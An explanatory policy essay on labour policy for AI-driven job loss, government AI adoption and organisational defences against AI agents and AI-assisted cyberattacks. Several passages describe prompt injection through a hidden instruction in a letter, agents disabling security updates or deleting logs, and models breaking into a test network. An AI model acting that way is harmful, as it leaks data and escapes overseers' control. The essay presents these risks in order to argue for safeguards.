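On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy (reprinted in full in Axios, 2026). Within two days, nearly 2,000 people had signed it. The signatories say that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" now.

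Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argues for acting quickly in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but they may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, though most of the signatories have no such connection.

People with very different forecasts could sign because the text is vague. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed it, although he has predicted that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He believes the companies are currently trying to replace workers, and wants to steer research towards AI that complements them. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had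 "steered" the steam engine.

Cochrane's objection is strong against attempts to decide for companies which kinds of AI to invent. It is much weaker against insurance for people who lose their jobs, because a government can insure workers without knowing how AI will develop.

### What could governments offer?

In his June essay, Amodei lists labour policies that range from collecting data to paying people permanently. The table orders the main ones by how large a commitment each requires from a government. Its last column shows what each would do for a graduate who can't get hired, since the evidence so far points mostly to that problem.

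| Option | Who pays | What would start it | Help for an unhired graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Taxpayers, modestly | Nothing; it can begin now | Makes the problem visible |
| Wage insurance | Government, from general taxes or a levy | A worker loses a job and takes a lower-paid one | None |
| Incentives to keep or train staff | Taxpayers, through grants and lost tax revenue | A rise in layoffs in exposed occupations | None from retention, some from training |
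| Income support or capital accounts | AI companies or investors, through taxes | A lasting fall in demand for workers | Considerable |

**Better data.** California has a monthly tracker of unemployment insurance claims, described in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026). Through May 2026, it showed no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI. But claims had risen among college-educated workers in those occupations, and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The tracker is cheap because it uses records the state already has. It can't show much about new graduates, who usually have too little work history to claim benefits.

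The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics has published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). A Danish-style survey that asks workers whether they and their employers use AI, then links the answers to pay records, would be even more useful. Without one, economists have to guess from job titles which workers AI has affected.

**Wage insurance** pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. The United States has tried it on a small scale for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, workers aged 50 or over could get up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, without having to retrain.

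A 54-year-old insurance clerk might earn $52,000 until her employer automates her work, then find that her best offer is $42,000. Wage insurance would pay her half of the $10,000 difference for two years, raising her income to $47,000 a year. The payments would total $10,000, and her income would return to $42,000 when they ended.

The payment gives her a reason to accept the job quickly, which saves the government money. If she would otherwise receive $450 a week in unemployment benefits, and would pay a fifth of her new wages in tax, the government gains about $2,650 for each month earlier she starts. It would recover the cost of her insurance if she started just under four months earlier.

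Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that workers eligible for the real programme got back to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, and that the programme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions. The result may not carry over to a large AI shock. Displaced factory workers could look for jobs in the rest of the economy, but wage insurance does nothing for someone who can't find any job. Two years is also short, since people who lose a long-held job often earn 15 to 25% less for the rest of their careers. The clerk's 19% pay cut is in that range.

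A government must also decide who qualifies. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* found that the wider trade programme had helped fewer than 75,000 new workers a year and rejected over 40% of petitions. It also excluded many service workers. A programme limited to AI layoffs would probably do worse, since even economists with millions of payroll records can't tell which losses are due to AI. Covering everyone who loses a job through no fault of their own would be better. If 500,000 people a year qualified and each received $10,000 in total, the programme would cost $5 billion a year before any savings.

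The money could also come partly from workers. *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance*, an older proposal, would combine wage insurance with individual savings accounts. Workers would pay into the accounts voluntarily, draw on them while unemployed and keep any unused money at retirement. That suits someone with twenty years of steady pay, but a 24-year-old would have almost nothing in the account.

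**Incentives to keep or retrain staff.** A tax credit for companies that avoid layoffs can be expensive because it also pays for jobs that were never in danger. If a company gets $5,000 for each worker it keeps, and only one in 20 would otherwise have lost their job, each job saved costs $100,000. Current evidence further weakens the case for a retention credit, because layoffs are not the main problem. The credit may even lead companies to hire fewer young people. A credit for hiring people into their first professional job would be better targeted, though employers would also claim it for many hires they had already planned.

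Retraining has a disappointing record, though it is popular with politicians. Brookings complains that training under the trade programme wasn't connected to actual job openings, so workers might never use it. AI may also become able to do the new work before the trainee finishes the course. Training at work is more promising, partly because staff are learning to do a job they already have. In Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied the chatbots and provided training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, though those workplaces may differ from others in other ways.

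If AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, temporary help would no longer be enough. Amodei suggests a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains. A capital account would instead give each person a stake in investments, so people without wages could still share in the profits.

Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, hundreds of times as much as the wage insurance above. Amodei expects rapid growth to provide the tax revenue. That might happen, but a government that promised the payments before that growth arrived would be relying on a forecast by someone whose company sells AI. Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund shows that a state can pay everyone, but the dividend is far too small to replace a salary.

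Capital accounts are more useful if opened early, because they need time to grow. At a 5% return after inflation, $5,000 invested at birth becomes about $12,000 after 18 years. Accounts opened this year would therefore do little for anyone who lost a job in 2030.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment before cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services. His plan would give graduates who can't find work a job and experience as well as an income. But it would need a lot of money, and some unemployed programmers would not be suited to care work.

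### Paying for a shock that may not come

The usual objection to these measures is that governments could spend heavily on a disaster that never happens. This is a much more serious problem for a basic income, which costs trillions even in good years, than for wage insurance or better data. Wage insurance largely avoids it because a government pays only when people lose wages. Better data, like better testing of models, is useful however AI develops.

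A government can prepare the larger programmes without starting them. It could pass a law that starts hiring credits if the employment rate of young graduates falls by, say, three percentage points relative to older graduates for two quarters in a row. A normal recession might also trigger the credits, because employers often stop hiring beginners first. But those graduates would need help too, so the money wouldn't all be wasted if AI hadn't caused the fall.

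### Governments as users of AI

AI could help governments run these programmes. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is falling dangerously behind the private sector in using AI. A government with much weaker tools than the companies it oversees can't check what they are doing or respond well when AI causes a crisis. It may also panic after such a crisis and adopt AI in a hurry.

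Forethought is just as worried about adopting AI too quickly. Someone could exploit the systems to influence a government's decisions, or an agency could put an unsafe model in charge of something important. Military adoption might also speed up an arms race and leave less time for safety research. The longer an agency waits, the more likely it is to rush later, so slow, steady adoption is safer than waiting or hurrying.

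An office that handles wage-insurance claims could start by having a model summarise each file while an official makes every decision. If the summaries proved accurate, the model could approve simple claims by itself, and officials would check a random sample. The model should never refuse a claim without a person reading it, because a wrongly refused worker may not be able to pay the rent. After a year, the office would know how often the model made mistakes, whereas an office that waited until a million claims arrived in one month would have to find out while deciding those people's claims.

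### Procurement, security and skills

Slow procurement is an obstacle. If an agency takes 18 months to buy a particular model, it will receive one that is several generations old. Forethought recommends making it simpler to buy AI and related services such as cloud computing. Contracts should also let an agency replace one model with another without repeating the purchasing process. American agencies had reason to want this in 2026, after the president's February order against Anthropic's models and the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

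Buying AI faster can weaken security if agencies skip the checks. An AI agent that reads letters from the public might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in one. If it also has access to tax records, it could leak them. Forethought recommends more investment in cybersecurity and tests before agencies use AI for high-stakes work. Agencies can also limit each agent to the permissions its task requires, keep logs, and require an official to approve anything that is hard to undo.

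Delaying adoption can also create security risks. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used them at work anyway. Civil servants probably behave similarly, so staff at a ministry without an approved tool may be pasting confidential documents into personal chatbot accounts.

Old computer systems and badly organised data also cause trouble, since a model can't check a claim against records it can't read. Forethought proposes modernising both and hiring more technical staff. Ordinary departments struggle to afford such staff, just as the bodies that test models do. But agencies need at least a few people who can tell when a supplier is exaggerating, or they will depend on suppliers for advice about the suppliers' own products.

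Forethought expects governments to remain slow to adopt AI, so it also wants people outside government to prepare for a late rush. They could start now, at little cost, by assembling emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies can borrow, and by working out which mistakes to avoid and which light safeguards would help.

A more troubling proposal is to develop private or foreign substitutes for key government functions, in case the federal government becomes too weak to perform them. A private group could reasonably keep a backup system for tracking disease outbreaks. But if a company took over paying benefits or defending public networks, citizens couldn't vote it out, and the government would have less reason to rebuild its own capacity.

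## What can other organisations do now?

A hospital or a town council can decide which AI agents may read its files, how quickly it patches its software, and what its staff will do if an AI supplier cuts them off, even though it can't inspect a frontier model or delay its release. Most of this is ordinary security and continuity planning, and none of it requires a new law.

### Rules for AI agents

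On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

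The agencies make dozens of recommendations. Five matter most to an organisation that buys agents instead of building them:

1. **List every AI tool and agent.** Nobody can switch off an agent they don't know about. The agencies recommend a register of agents, with access refused to any that aren't on it. Managers should ask staff what they use without threatening punishment, since many people use chatbots at work without permission.
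2. **Give each agent the least access that works.** A calendar assistant needs one person's meetings, not everyone's. Passwords and keys should expire when the job ends, and the system should check permissions before each action, not just when the agent starts.
3. **Keep actions reversible.** Agents misread instructions and find bad shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a server's running time, for example, might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Staff need a way to restore the earlier state.
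4. **Keep logs that the agent can't change.** In another of the agencies' examples, someone asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the evidence. A person should review any request to delete logs.
5. **Require human approval for costly actions.** The organisation decides which actions need approval, and the agent never does.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, because removing an unnecessary form, for example, is safer than automating it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adds, in a summary reprinted by New Business, that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. In a small charity one person might do all five jobs, but a colleague needs to be able to stop the agent when that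 person is away.

### Repairing software faster

Even organisations that use no AI have to deal with attackers who do. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, is about attacks in which AI agents run existing hacking tools. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency's view that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents look for old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key, and for now they are noisy enough to detect easily.

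A week later the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by an AISI test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes how AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

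In some ways the test exaggerates the danger. Nobody was defending the network, a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The NCSC says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the low cost is bad news for small organisations that have relied on not being worth a skilled criminal's time.

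The NCSC's first priority for organisations is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to install security updates on the rest within hours. An organisation should replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that it can't update or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. The next priorities are stronger logins, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

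These jobs are urgent. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. It also reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which also beat Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. If the gap holds, an equally capable open-weight model would come out between January and March 2027.

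Installing updates within hours has its own risk, because a faulty update can stop a working system. A sensible compromise is to test the update on a few machines, keep the old version ready, and install the update everywhere else later the same day. Small IT teams will also have to choose what to fix first. In May the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to fix newly found flaws, according to Computer Weekly.

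Even good prevention will sometimes fail, as it did in Zero Energy. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, watch for suspicious behaviour and have a response plan. Rehearsing the plan shows whether it works. Staff might discover, for instance, that the emergency phone list is stored on a server that an attacker could lock.

### Losing a supplier overnight

Anthropic apologised to customers when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, but it gave them no notice. VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that sessions ended and new requests went to older models. Customers could therefore keep working with a weaker model until Fable 5 returned.

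An organisation may next lose access to all of a supplier's models at once. President Trump's order to federal agencies in February covered all of Anthropic's models, so the agencies could not have switched to an older Claude. A supplier can also go bankrupt or be attacked.

Automatic replacement can also cause errors, because an agent tested with one model may misread its instructions when it runs on another. PulseAugur's *Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 over US export control directive* recommends a "circuit breaker", software that stops sending requests to a suspended model, since repeated attempts cost money and leave tasks unfinished. The work can then go to a backup model, but it should go to a person if nobody has tested the backup on that task.

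| Fallback | What it covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Loss of one model | No help if the supplier itself is unavailable |
| Another supplier's model | Loss of one company | Needs its own contract, security checks and tests |
| Open-weight model on the organisation's own computers | Loss of every outside AI service | The organisation must run and secure it |
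| Staff with written instructions | Loss of all AI | Slow, and people forget how to do the work |

A fallback plan can fit on one page. For each task that depends on AI, it states how long the organisation can manage without the tool, what replaces it, who decides to switch and when someone last tested the replacement. The organisation should keep its own copies of its model instructions, documents and logs so it can move to another supplier. Its contracts should require suppliers to give notice before changing the model, though no contract can guarantee notice of a government order.

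The June order formally applied only to foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If a supplier could enforce such an order selectively, half the nurses on a hospital ward might lose a tool that the other half still had, so the fallback has to work for a whole team.

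### A regional hospital's first year

A hospital with 3,000 staff might have an AI agent that orders gloves, linen and other routine supplies, a dictation tool that drafts doctors' notes, and an unknown number of people who paste text into chatbots.

| When | Step | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Put one executive in charge of AI and cyber risk, with a deputy for nights and weekends | Chief executive |
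| | List the AI tools in use | Medical director for clinical tools, department heads for the rest |
| | Disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody needs | Head of IT |
| | Remove the ordering agent's access to anything except orders and stock | Head of purchasing |
| First three months | Begin repairing internet-facing systems within hours, and protect the agent's logs | Security manager |
| | Isolate medical machines that can't be updated | Head of medical equipment |
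| | Test a fallback for each AI tool | The department that uses it |
| | Rehearse a weekend without computers | Emergency planning officer |
| First year | Replace the most dangerous old systems | Finance director |
| | Require suppliers to meet a security standard | Head of purchasing |
| | Check a sample of the agent's actions against its logs | Internal auditor |
| | Decide whether the agent may do more | Executive in charge, with the board's approval |

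The first week's steps need almost no money. The old medical machines are harder to secure, because the hospital may need a scanner whose maker no longer updates its software. The head of medical equipment can put such a scanner on a separate network, where it can send images to the hospital's archive but can't reach the internet.

Suppose the ordering agent prepares 120 orders a day and saves ten minutes on each, or 20 hours of work a day. Checking every order for two minutes would use up four of those hours, and by the hundredth order the checker would probably be approving without reading. The head of purchasing therefore requires approval only for orders above $1,000, new suppliers and changed bank details. About ten orders a day need approval, and checking them takes 20 minutes. The rest wait an hour before they go out, so that someone can cancel them. The payment system, which the agent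 can't change, allows at most $20,000 of unapproved orders a day. An attacker who took over the agent on Friday evening could waste at most $60,000 by the end of Sunday.

If the hospital lost the agent for 18 days, as customers lost Fable 5, it would lose 360 hours of staff time. With a backup model that saved seven minutes per order instead of ten, it would lose only 108. If testing the backup takes eight hours every quarter, or 32 hours a year, it saves more time than it takes as long as an outage like this happens at least once every eight years or so. For a tool that saves only an hour a day, written instructions would be enough.

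A hospital could rehearse for its AI supplier cutting off access at 5 pm on a Friday, and for an attack on its patient records an hour later. The exercise would test whether the pharmacy can still find out which patients need insulin.

Priorities differ between organisations. A ten-person charity mainly needs automatic updates, strong logins, an offline backup and a rule that no AI agent can use the bank account. A water company should first make sure that nobody can reach its pump controls from the internet. Researchers set up their own servers and agents, so a university will never have a complete list of them and should block unlisted agents from important systems.

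### Boards, insurers, auditors and civil society

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A head of IT usually can't approve millions for new equipment, but a board can. ramsac's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which summarises a Five Eyes message from June, says that boards and executives own this risk and can't simply delegate it. A board could ask every month how long urgent fixes took to reach internet-facing systems, and how quickly staff stopped each agent in the last test. It should also reconsider the risks it has already accepted, since the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

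Boards can also use their organisations' buying power. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025) highlights the NCSC's advice to make suppliers meet Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed standard for basic security. One hospital has little influence over a large software company, but fifty hospitals buying together could refuse suppliers that don't meet the standard.

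Insurers see claims from many clients, so they can learn which precautions are linked to smaller losses. They could charge less to clients that prove their backups work, and publish anonymous figures for others to use. But they may exclude AI losses from their policies, because these are hard to insure when a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, as a flood does.

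An auditor can pick ten of an agent's actions at random and ask who authorised each one. Public auditors can also compare organisations. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, draws on its work across government for guides such as *Cyber security and resilience* (2025). In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands on users of AI agents to grow and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduce risks. Auditors should look beyond those records, because watching someone restore a backup is much better evidence than a signed form.

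Professional bodies can set expectations that apply to their members wherever they work. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, recommends training staff with AI situations they could meet in their own jobs. For an accountant, that might be an AI agent that has approved a false invoice. A professional body could also specify what members must check before signing work done by AI, which would help an employee whose manager wants to skip the checks.

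Patients can't see a hospital's logs, and in an emergency they can't choose another hospital. A patients' group can collect complaints from many hospitals and notice when the same AI tool is causing the same mistake. Trade unions can do the same for staff, and large charities could share a security technician with small ones. In California, where members of the public can report critical AI incidents to the state, a group with technical staff could file much better reports than most individuals.

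### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for ordinary security measures is stronger than the evidence for the newer rules for agents. The NCSC, which investigates attacks, says good practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. But that claim rests on its judgment of past cases rather than a comparison between organisations that took precautions and similar ones that didn't. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents, which also suggests that monitoring can work.

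Some of the evidence on human review comes from an AISI report about a test that went wrong, in which the agents had access to the open internet. According to ICAEW, AISI found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. That is encouraging, but one incident can't show how often a reviewer would catch a problem.

The Five Eyes guidance gives no figures for how much harm any of its rules prevents. The agencies admit that gaps in current testing methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. DIGIT reports that the NCSC issued interim advice on agents after the summer's incidents and expects good practice to change as evidence develops. The case for fallback plans rests on examples such as Fable 5 rather than measured results.

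Some of the rules hardly need a trial. An agent without access to the payroll can't pay anyone, unless it finds a way around the restriction. Human approval is much less certain to work, because people get tired and learn to trust a system that is usually right. The hospital could measure this with little effort by adding ten false orders a month and counting how many the checker rejects. If the checker misses half of them, the hospital needs lower spending limits or fewer, more careful checks.

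### What does caution cost?

The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Critics can fairly object that this rules out much of what would make agents valuable. For example, an agent that searched hospital records for patients whose follow-up scans nobody had booked might save lives, but those records are sensitive.

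In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cybersecurity, starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more freedom. Most of the precautions are also a small burden compared with the benefits. The hospital's ordering agent saves 20 hours each day, and the approvals take up 20 minutes of that.

Limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the part of the Five Eyes guidance that sacrifices the most benefit. The limit is reasonable for agents that can act on important systems, since even leading AI companies have failed to contain their own, but it is too strict for an agent that can only read and make suggestions. The hospital could run the follow-up agent inside its own network, with no way to change a record or send data out, and have it give a nurse a list of names each morning. The agent would still miss some patients,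 so staff should continue their existing checks and compare the results for a few months. This goes further than the guidance allows, but refusing to try it could harm more patients than a careful trial would.

Caution also has drawbacks in security, because attackers don't wait for approval. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In a hospital, for example, a defensive agent that disconnected a suspicious computer at 3 am might cut off a monitor in intensive care. The hospital can let AI look for flaws and raise alarms at any hour, and let it disconnect office computers by itself, since staff can easily reconnect them. For clinical equipment, the agent should call the person on duty instead.
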